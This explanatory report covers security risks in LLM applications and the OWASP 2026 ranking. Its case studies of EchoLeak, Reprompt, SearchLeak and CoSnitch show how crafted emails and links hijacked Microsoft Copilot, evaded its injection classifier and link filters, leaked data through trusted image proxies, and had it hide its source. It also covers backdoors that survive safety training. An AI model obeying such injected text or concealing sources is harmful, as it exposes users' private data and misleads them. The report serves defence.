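# Mitigating security risks in large language models: measures, risk ranking, shared standards and work across disciplines

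## How language-model systems are attacked, and what counts as a mitigation

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Companies build products around these models, including chatbots, search tools and agents, which are models that can act by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. These products have the usual security problems of software, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. They also have weaknesses that come from the model itself. Text that the model reads can hijack it, tampered training data can corrupt it, a thief or a competitor can copy it, and its answers can disclose information the user is not authorized to see.

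Security engineers have measures against all of these weaknesses, but no measure is complete. Those against the first weakness, prompt injection, are incomplete because of how a model takes in text.

### One stream of tokens

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. An application built on the model assembles one sequence containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, any documents it has fetched, and the results of any tools it has called. This sequence, the context window, is the model's only input. Developers mark its parts with labels and delimiters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* describes these marks as useful engineering practice but not a hard security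 boundary.

Databases once had a similar flaw. A website that looks up customers by surname sends the database a command containing whatever the visitor typed. Careless sites pasted that text straight into the command, so a visitor could type part of a command instead of a surname and the database might carry it out. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. Parameterised queries prevent it. The site sends the command with a blank for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the blank. The database then treats the text only as a surname to search for, even if it looks like a command.

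The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces many security holes in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which also makes SQL injection possible. But the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain that SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix, which may never exist. Even SQL injection, which had a proper fix, peaked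 only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) give a mathematical version of the argument in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider models that use the same function to turn trusted and untrusted tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), and ask how well anyone could tell from a vector whether its source was trusted. If both kinds of token are equally common, the best possible guesser errs at a rate of ½ × (1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the guesser is still wrong 5% of the time.

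The overlap is obvious for single tokens, since the word "send" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. For the vectors deeper in the network, which already mix in context, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap without proving it. They add that finite training cannot certify correct behaviour on the unlimited ways to encode the same content. They conclude that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that refusals and tool permissions stay the same when an attacker merely rewrites text in another form. This conclusion does not show how often attacks succeed.

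The proof does not apply to designs that use separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which parts of the input can influence which computations, or policy engines outside the model that decide what it may do. Policy engines are the most practical of these today because a company can add one to a model it did not train. Researchers are also trying to change the models themselves. *Multi-Stream LLMs (2026)* describes two small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, that keep system, user and reply text in separate streams. Without any special training against attacks, they resisted prompt injection better than versions trained on the same data in a single stream. The attacks came through the user stream, so the test is weaker evidence of how the models would handle a malicious document that an agent fetches.

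### Four threats to one assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that runs on a model rented from a developer. The assistant reads email from outside the company, searches internal documents such as contracts and price lists, and can send email on an employee's behalf.

Narisetty and colleagues set out the usual assumptions about which inputs such a system can trust. The system prompt and whatever the employee types count as trusted, although someone could trick an employee into pasting in a stranger's text. Incoming mail, retrieved documents, tool results and stored memory count as untrusted. This includes documents from internal folders, because some of them, such as a supplier's contract, were written by outsiders.

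Attacks on the assistant can damage three properties, namely confidentiality, integrity and availability. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, takes these from older security standards. Confidentiality means that information is kept from people who are not authorised to see it, integrity means accuracy and completeness, and availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it.

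| Threat | Asset attacked | Point of entry | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: text that makes a model act against the intent of the application's developer | The system's actions and the data within its reach | The user's message (direct), or an email, document or web page (indirect) | Integrity, often confidentiality, sometimes availability |
| Poisoning: tampering with training data, a model, or stored data the model later reads, so that its behaviour changes | The model's behaviour | Public web pages, datasets, downloaded models, document stores | Integrity, sometimes availability |
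| Model theft: taking a model's weights, or reproducing its abilities from its answers without permission | The weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model, or its abilities | Servers and accounts with access to the weights, or the ordinary query interface | Confidentiality |
| Leakage: disclosure of training data, company data, user data or hidden instructions to someone not entitled to it | The information itself | Ordinary queries, injected text, faulty permissions | Confidentiality |

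An attacker needs only the company's email address to attempt an injection against the assistant. The attacker sends an email, and when an employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the attacker's text enters the context window beside the employee's request. If the model acts on that text, the assistant may search the contract folder and email what it finds to the attacker. Sending data to a place the attacker controls is called exfiltration. The employee has done nothing wrong and, as NIST points out, is often the one harmed. Injected text can also keep the model busy with a pointless task or stop it from using its search tool.

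Poisoning works earlier and can last longer. Developers collect training text from many public sources, and anyone who controls one can plant text there. The aim may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the assistant, the trigger could be a phrase in an incoming email. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both a customer's further training and additional safety training, so the company could not count on removing one by training the model further for its own needs. An attacker might also slip a false document into the company's files. CEN-CENELEC includes tampering with retrieved data in its definition of data poisoning, so an instruction planted in a stored document is both poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

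Theft mostly hurts the developer, because the company in the example never holds the weights. Someone might take the weights from the developer's servers, or send the model many questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Theft can still affect the company, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without its guardrails (the filters and rules the developer put around it) and take their time searching it for weaknesses. If the company has trained its own version on past correspondence, that version's weights may hold fragments of the letters.

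A language-model system can leak data without being attacked. For example, if someone leaves a salary file open to all staff, the assistant can quote it when an employee asks an innocent question about pay. Deliberate attempts to extract data can also be simple. NIST reports research in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

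The categories overlap because injection and poisoning are methods of attack, while leakage is a result. If a prompt injection makes a system email out a contract, the incident counts as both injection and leakage, so any count of incidents depends on how such cases are classified.

### Risk, and the part of it that remains

CEN-CENELEC uses the EU AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Security staff usually call these likelihood and impact. Anyone can write to the company, so it should expect attempted attacks. It can influence how often they succeed and how much an attacker gains when one does.

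Reducing only the likelihood that an attack succeeds gives weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 malicious emails and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If an attacker sends a hundred emails, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Limits on impact do not weaken with repeated attempts. If the assistant can send mail only to colleagues, an injection may still hijack it, but it cannot send a contract directly to a stranger.

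That restriction is an instance of least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. The standards body ETSI requires this in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which allows an AI system permissions on other systems only as its function requires and only after a risk assessment. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing text from some party has its privileges reduced to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. The rule is easy to understand, but it makes the assistant less useful. An assistant that loses its sending rights whenever it opens outside mail cannot answer that mail without help, which may be much of what the company wanted it for.

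Residual risk is the risk that remains after the company has put its measures in place. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. In related advice on agents, the Australian cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK ask organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. For the example company, that could mean an assistant that drafts replies for people to send.

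### Five kinds of measure

Security writers often call anything that lowers a risk a mitigation, as does NIST. CEN-CENELEC defines mitigation more narrowly, as limiting the negative consequences of a particular incident. It uses "measure" for any technical or organisational action against an identified risk. Under these definitions, a filter that stops a malicious email from reaching the model is a measure but not a mitigation.

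The draft standard groups measures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control an attack. Most of the examples come from ETSI's requirements, although ETSI does not sort them under these headings.

Prevention stops an attack from succeeding. ETSI requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each model component they share. A customer who downloads a component can compare its hash with the published one before loading it, and reject the file if someone has altered it in transit.

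The draft defines detection as identifying an attack or attempted attack. System logs serve this purpose. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed tool calls in the assistant's log may reveal an attack early.

A response is what people do once they know about an incident. ETSI requires an incident management plan, and the company's plan might require the person on duty to suspend the assistant's access to mail. Resolving the incident means removing its cause and restoring normal operation. If someone has tampered with the document store, the company can restore a copy from before the tampering, but only if it has kept one and knows roughly when the tampering began.

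Control is the least obvious of the five. CEN-CENELEC uses the word for measures that limit, contain or manage the consequences of attacks over time, either continuously or under set conditions. The rule that the assistant may write only to colleagues is a control because it limits who the assistant can write to, even when nobody has noticed a hostile instruction. It does not keep such instructions out of the context window.

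### Who can apply which measure

ETSI assigns these duties to several groups. Developers create or adapt the model or system. System operators deploy and maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity, and end-users work with the system. One organisation can hold several roles. The example company is the system operator for its assistant and the data custodian for its documents, and it also becomes a developer if it trains the model further.

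Each group can act on only some of the layers. The developer chooses the training data, guards the weights and can train the model to resist injected instructions, but does not control who can open the company's salary file. The company decides which tools the assistant gets, what it logs and which folders it can search. It cannot inspect the developer's training data and, because it rents the model, cannot retrain the original. An employee can refuse to paste in a suspicious message or to approve a strange draft, but can do little else.

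If the rented model had a backdoor, the company and the developer would need each other's help. The company might notice the odd behaviour first, and it could cut off the assistant's mail at once. To find the cause, the developer would have to know where the training data came from. ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, on the grounds that poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, if at all. Meanwhile, many other firms may be running the same poisoned model. NIST observes that separate organisations often carry out data collection, training, deployment and application development, so a weakness in one model can spread to a wide range of products.

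Splitting work in this way can easily leave nobody responsible for a task. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) lists accountability gaps among the risks of agents in announcing the guidance it wrote with the Australian centre and the other agencies. ETSI's remedy is to require developers to warn operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, and to require operators to warn end-users. An operator warned about prompt injection cannot repair the model either, but can still remove the assistant's permission to send mail.

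## How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026, by vote and by incident record

The example company cannot fix every weakness in its assistant at once, so it must choose which to fix first. A common starting point is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its documents have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents.

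OWASP (2026) released the third edition of its risk list in August 2026 for developers, software architects and security teams. It explains each risk, gives attack scenarios and recommends measures. For the two earlier editions, practitioners ranked the risks by vote alone. This time OWASP also counted recorded incidents, and the top risk by that count was different from the top risk by vote.

### The new order

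| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching someone not entitled to it |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or freedom to act than the task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, datasets and software from outside suppliers |
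| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data, models or stored documents |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that disrupts the service, runs up bills or lets someone clone the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong but believable output that a person or program acts on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of the system prompt and other text not meant for users |
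| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that picks documents for the model |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing the model's output unchecked to a browser, database or other software |

Unbounded consumption rose four places, the most of any risk. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary that quotes the OWASP document at length, attributes this to a new emphasis on cost, because an attacker can trigger very expensive computation while paying almost nothing. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Limiting the number of requests is therefore not enough to cap costs.

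Both the vote and the incident record supported moving excessive agency up three places. OWASP traces this risk to three causes, all of which could be present in the company's assistant. Its mail tool might be able to send messages when the task only requires reading them, its database account might be able to delete records when it only needs to look them up, and it might send a contract without asking anyone to confirm. Jeremy London of Keeper Security links the rise to companies' use of agents, which had become normal by 2026. When OWASP first drew up the list, most applications were simple chat interfaces.

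Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, is sceptical of that ranking. He argues that restricting a system leaves it less secure, because it needs enough freedom to find and close its own security gaps. That may be true of an agent whose job is to repair software, but it is a poor reason to let a mail assistant delete database records.

Improper output handling fell from fifth to last, although OWASP widened the entry. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, attributes the drop to the other risks becoming more urgent, not to this one becoming safer. Ranks are relative, so a risk can grow while its rank falls.

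### How the votes and incidents were combined

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that for the incident record, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, and found that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, did not affect the ranking.

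Wilson is also chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security vendor. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, advises reading Wilson's commentary with both roles in mind. OWASP (2026) lists security vendors among its sponsors in the press release for the new edition, where one vendor, Palo Alto Networks, says it contributed to the list. Vendors have an interest in which risks rank high, so there is good reason to check the vote against other evidence.

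The incidents are a light check on the vote, counting for one quarter of the ranking while the vote counts for three quarters. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product, and a single noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They say a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incidents differ widely, but not to rewrite the list.

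An example with invented numbers, not OWASP's, shows how much this choice matters. Suppose each risk gets one score from 0 to 10 for votes and another for incidents, and its final score is their weighted average.

| | Vote score | Incident score | Final score at 75/25 | Final score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 9 | 2 | 7.25 | 5.5 |
| Risk B | 5 | 8 | 5.75 | 6.5 |

With the same votes and incidents, Risk A ranks first when the vote counts for 75% of the score and incidents for 25%, but second when they count equally. The order changes when the vote's weight drops below 60%. At 75/25, a risk that trails in the vote can overtake another only if its lead in incidents is more than three times its deficit in votes. Risk B trails by 4 points in the vote, so it would need an incident lead of more than 12, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 10.

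### Prompt injection and the "defense effect"

Prompt injection looks like risk A. Practitioners voted it the greatest risk, but by incident count alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's document attributes this to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as arguing that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" and the count understates the risk.

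Invicti calls this effect the main reason prompt injection keeps first place. According to ReversingLabs, however, the 75/25 split determines every final position, so the explanation did not change prompt injection's rank. It is a reason to trust the vote over the incident count, and it depends on several claims.

One is that companies put a lot of effort into stopping injection, which is easy to believe because OWASP has ranked it the biggest risk for three editions in a row.

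The effort must also work, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If that is right, better detection by the models probably isn't keeping the incident count low, but limits on what a hijacked model can do might be. If the assistant can write only to colleagues, a successful injection may not cause an incident that anyone could report.

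The argument also depends on failed attacks not being publicly recorded. That is mostly true, because vulnerability databases list flaws in products and harm databases list harms, but neither logs blocked attempts.

Even if all this holds, a low count may fairly reflect the residual risk at a company with good defences. It would understate the risk at a company with no defences, and would mislead that company if it took the count as a reason not to build any. But attackers should still be succeeding against undefended companies, and some of those incidents should reach the databases. To explain their absence, OWASP would need to show either that very few companies are undefended or that many undefended companies do not report incidents, and non-reporting is not an effect of defences.

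Companies also work hard to protect confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranked high by both vote and incidents. It may rank high by incidents because data often leaks by accident, with no attacker to stop, and because many countries require companies to report leaks of personal data. Still, heavy spending on defence does not by itself keep a risk out of the public record.

### What else could keep the count low

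Under-reporting could have the same effect. Public vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products that many organisations use and a supplier can fix. An assistant that one company built for its own staff rarely fits that description. The company may not even notice an attack, because a hijacked assistant uses its normal account and permissions.

Providers also fix some flaws without public notice. When a provider fixes a hosted service on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the provider has less reason to publish an entry.

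The databases may list other injections under a different name. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to the official document, describes a diagram in which OWASP arranges the ten risks in rings. The outer ring contains the ways into a system, the middle ring the weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre the final impacts. A single incident can involve all three. With the emailed contract, injection was the way in, excessive agency made the attack worse, and disclosure was the impact. If a report mentions only the lost contract, a classifier has no reason to file the incident under injection.

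The results fit this explanation fairly well. Disclosure and misinformation, which are outcomes, rank high by incidents, while injection, which is a cause, ranks low. But damaging injections may also be less common than practitioners believe, since attackers who can use a stolen password have little need to hijack an assistant.

Better data could separate these possibilities. Researchers could test the defence effect using logs that include blocked attempts. Many attempts with few successes would support it, while few attempts would count against it. They could also compare incident rates at companies with strong and weak defences. To find mislabelled injections, reviewers could sample the 6,639 records and note each one's cause and outcome separately. Under-reporting is harder to measure because researchers would need data on incidents that never became public, perhaps from insurers, confidential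 surveys or regulators.

European regulators have just begun to receive reports of exploited vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, as Constantin reports, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team of a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The duty covers products, not the way a company deploys an agent. It would probably apply to a flaw in an assistant sold as part of a mail program, but not to excessive permissions that a company gave its own assistant. OWASP could use these reports only if the authorities published figures from them.

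### Misinformation: few votes, many incidents

Misinformation has the widest gap on the list between vote and incident record. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top by recorded incidents. It rose from ninth to seventh.

Invicti gives the example of a developer's assistant that files an urgent report about a security flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The harm can be greater when the model's output goes straight into another program. For example, a company's assistant might misread a price list and send a customer the wrong quote before anyone checks it.

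Mend.io (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, suggests that security practitioners think mainly about attackers, and these failures don't involve an attacker. This is plausible, and it means the vote and the count may have measured different things. A practitioner can know that models often make mistakes and still rank misinformation low, because correcting them is another team's job. Patel similarly describes the vote as a record of what practitioners worry about and the incident data as a record of what has caused harm.

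OWASP's count measures only how often incidents happened, so three wasted hours and a stolen customer database count as one incident each. The count therefore doesn't support Mend.io's conclusion that the most expensive failures are those without an attacker.

The choice of databases may also have raised misinformation's rank. People who receive a wrong answer can often see the error, and a database of AI harms is a natural place to record it. A vulnerability database would leave out most such errors. Even so, misinformation's high count is better evidence than injection's low one, because the recorded errors were at least observed, while missing injections may have been blocked, hidden, mislabelled or never attempted.

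### Where the four threats fall

Prompt injection and poisoning each have their own entry, although some poisoning can also fall under other entries. A tampered model that a company downloads can come under supply chain, and a false document planted in a search index can come under vector and embedding weaknesses. Leakage falls mainly under sensitive information disclosure, but leaks of hidden instructions have a separate entry.

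Model theft had its own entry in 2023, in tenth place, but OWASP merged it into unbounded consumption in the 2025 edition and has kept it there. This makes sense for copying a model through its query interface, which takes a great many queries, so a limit on use makes it slower and more expensive. It does not fit the theft of weights from a developer's servers, which requires no queries. The merged entry's sixth place is also a poor measure of the danger of theft, because the entry covers overloaded services and inflated bills as well.

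OWASP now limits the list to models that work as components inside an application. A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. The company's assistant answers questions and also sends mail, so it is a borderline case, for which OWASP advises reading both lists. A citation of an entry by its code also needs the year, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026.

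The ranking describes the whole field, not any particular organisation. A chatbot with no tools has little excessive agency to correct, and for a laboratory that trains models on public web pages, poisoning may be a greater threat than anything ranked above it. Respan recommends identifying which feature of the system exposes it to each of the ten risks. Eric concludes from OWASP's diagram that there is no standard order for fixing the risks, because an organisation first has to decide which impact it would be least able to withstand. For the example company, that might be the loss of its contracts, and it would then rate its assistant's risks with that loss in mind.

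## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant much like the example company's. When an employee asks a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, chats and internal sites, adds the passages it finds to the context window and writes an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders cannot ask Copilot questions, but they can email the people who use it.

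In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot pass internal data to the sender. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click anything. The attack worked once the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the email to answer it.

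Microsoft fully fixed the flaw in May 2025, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of security flaws.

### Severity and harm

Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows how each score breaks down. Both assessors judged that an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality could be severe. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, but the US database judged that neither was the case.

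The record is titled "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", but its description includes the phrase "AI command injection". Anyone who sorted incidents by title rather than cause would count EchoLeak as leakage.

Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, according to the discoverers' report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Three days after the disclosure, CISA also recorded no exploitation. Victims would have had trouble noticing the theft, so a lack of complaints would prove little. Microsoft could check more easily than victims could, because in the zero-click version the stolen data passed through one of its own services.

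### The layers and why each one failed

The email first had to reach Copilot's context window. Copilot retrieves only text that seems relevant to the user's question, so the researchers wrote a long email that covered many ordinary office subjects. Many different questions would then retrieve some part of it.

Microsoft runs a classifier meant to catch injected instructions before the model reads them. The researchers got their email past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Business email is full of instructions to people, so a classifier strict enough to stop this message would probably also have blocked many legitimate ones. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections for training such classifiers.

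Copilot could not send email by itself, so the researchers used web addresses to get data out. When a browser requests an address, the server receives the text of that address. If Copilot wrote a link with a line from a contract inside the address, whoever owned the server could read that line once the user clicked. Microsoft had already tried to prevent this through link redaction, which removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But the filter did not recognise the less common ways to write a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot used for formatting.

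**Automatic image loading.** A link leaks data only if the victim clicks it. Browsers load images automatically, and an image's address can carry data just as a link's can. The redaction filter had the same gap for images, so automatic loading removed the last step that depended on the victim.

Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which lists where the browser may load images from. The policy should have stopped data from leaking through an image request even after the other layers failed, and it did block images from the researchers' own server. However, the list had nearly thirty entries, some of which covered every server under a Microsoft domain, and one Teams service on the list would fetch any outside address on request. The browser asked Teams for the image, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the researchers' server with the stolen data in the address. The policy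 could not block that second request because it controlled only which servers the browser contacted.

Copilot also normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have led a suspicious employee to the email. The researchers included a request in the email not to mention it, and Copilot did not mention it.

An attacker who can practise on a similar system can solve the four layers one at a time and send the finished email once. The researchers first built a version that needed a click, then one through SharePoint that needed the victim to accept an invitation, and then the zero-click version through Teams. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attempts, only one attempt in ten thousand would pass all four, but that estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who can work on each layer separately.

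### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the model retrieve the private data and send it out.

Copilot had all three, and taking away any one would have broken the chain:

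- **Without private data**, the model could still have obeyed the email, but it would have had nothing worth stealing.
- **Without untrusted content**, the email would never have entered the context window, and Copilot would have answered the employee's question normally.
- **Without a way out**, Copilot might have written a contract clause into an image address, but no request would have left the company. The employee would have seen a broken image.

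In the last case, the injection still succeeds. The test covers only data theft, so a system that passes it can still give a false answer or delete a file because of something it read.

The route by which data leaves is also easy to overlook. Copilot could not send mail on its own, but it could leak data when its answer was displayed. Even if the example company's assistant only drafts replies for people to send, the company would have to check what happens when the assistant's text appears on a screen, including whether the browser loads images from addresses that the model wrote.

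An attacker may also learn a single bit of information just by observing whether the assistant used a certain tool (Microsoft, 2025). Twenty such observations could reveal a six-digit login code, because the code has a million possible values and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

Most businesses will not want to cut off an assistant's access to private data or outside email, since it would then be of little use in an office. Suppliers therefore usually block the route by which data could be sent out. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others, and says the suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually this way.

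That history is also why Willison (2025) disputes how new EchoLeak was. Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for attacks in which untrusted text directs a model to trusted data. Ravia argues that narrower names help engineers build narrower defences, as happened with a common kind of memory error. Willison sees no new pattern and no need for the term, because models have never been able to take account of where their tokens came from. He is right about the cause, but Ravia's term does at least suggest a rule that software could enforce: a stranger's email should not determine what happens to the company's files.

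### Measures that prevent the injection and measures that limit the damage

Reddy and Gujral propose many measures. The table sorts the main ones by what they would do against an attack like EchoLeak.

| Measure | What it does | Prevents the injection or limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Separating prompt parts | Marks outside text so that the model treats it as material to read, not as orders | Prevents, unreliably |
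| Input filtering | Removes suspicious wording and outside web addresses before the model reads them | Prevents, unreliably |
| Provenance-based access | Keeps outside email out of answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it | Prevents most cases, and limits the damage in the rest |
| Output filtering | Removes unapproved links, images and secrets from the answer before anyone sees it | Limits the damage |
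| Strict limits on outbound requests | Stops browsers and servers from contacting unapproved addresses | Limits the damage |
| Human approval | Asks the user before the system contacts an outside address | Limits the damage |

Provenance-based access, which uses a record of where each text came from, looks the strongest of these defenses against EchoLeak. Retrieval software could apply it before the model reads anything, so the wording of the attacker's email would not matter. If the user asked for a summary of a stranger's message, the software could leave internal documents out of that request. This would make it harder to answer questions that need both outside messages and internal documents, such as whether a supplier's latest offer matches the contract on file.

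Reddy and Gujral also match measures to attack steps in a table, but it is based only on their reasoning because they ran no experiments. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, yet their table marks this measure as failing against zero-click theft. Their text is more convincing than the table, since an email that stays out of the context window cannot affect the answer.

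Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The injection classifier is probabilistic, and so is Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of separating outside text from the rest of the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around or throughout the outside text, or encodes it, and tells the model not to obey anything in it. Permission checks and fixed rules about links are deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can build them, and aims to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm.

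EchoLeak got past both classifiers and fixed rules. The link filter and the list of allowed sites were fixed rules that may have worked every time on the cases they covered, but they did not cover other ways of writing a link or a Teams service that fetched outside pages. Gaps in fixed rules are easier to repair than gaps in a classifier. Microsoft could add the other link formats to the filter once it knew about them, whereas nobody can list every way of wording a request.

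Reddy and Gujral suggest a signed media proxy, a server through which every image must pass. This would be a stricter outbound limit that does not rely on a list of trusted domains. With such proxies, the application usually attaches a cryptographic signature to each image address it approves, and the proxy refuses the rest. An address that the model made up would have no valid signature, whichever company's domain it named.

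Customers could do little of this themselves. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, which would have reduced what an attacker could reach. Labelling its contracts would have been worthwhile for the example company, even though it would not have fixed the flaw.

More layers also have drawbacks. Microsoft's developer guide *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists delays, false alarms and extra engineering work among them, and advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed.

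### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

In 2026 Varonis, which sells data-security products, published three more ways to steal data through Copilot. Each began when the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained a prompt, and Copilot ran it as if the victim had typed it.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers. Copilot removed private details from the web addresses it fetched, but only on the first request, so the researchers obtained the details by having Copilot repeat the request. Their server could then reply with further instructions, and the theft continued after the victim closed the chat. Because those instructions came later, nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would take. Microsoft had patched the flaw by 14 January 2026 (Underhill,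 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*).

SearchLeak affected the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which had access to company mail, calendars and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses. First, Copilot ran the prompt in a link. Second, the browser displayed Copilot's answer as it was being written, but Microsoft's software neutralised dangerous formatting only after the answer was finished, so an image could load before then. Third, the list of allowed image sources included Bing, whose image search would fetch an outside address. In the demonstration, the researchers stole the subject line of an email, which can sometimes contain a login code.

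Varonis explains that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Without the prompt, the attacker could not have put an image into the answer. Earlier clean-up would have disabled the image, and without Bing the browser would have refused to load it. Microsoft could therefore have stopped the attack by fixing any one weakness, but attackers could still have used the other two in another attack.

The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it only 6.5. The score in the US database was again 7.5. An organisation that ranks repairs by score alone would give SearchLeak a very different priority depending on which score it used.

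The third attack, CoSnitch, also targeted Copilot Personal. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers found part of it by asking Copilot why a prompt in a link could not run automatically. Copilot's answer revealed an undocumented setting that made the prompt run automatically. The researchers then had Copilot read a connected Gmail account and send the contents out using its ordinary ability to fetch web pages. They also showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary, which is both poisoning and injection. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 18 August 2026.

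| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's part | Asks Copilot a question | Clicks a link | Clicks a link | Clicks a link |
| Source of the injected text | An email | The link | The link | The link, or a web page for the memory attack |
| Way out | An image loaded through Teams | Copilot's own web requests | An image loaded through Bing | Copilot's own web requests |
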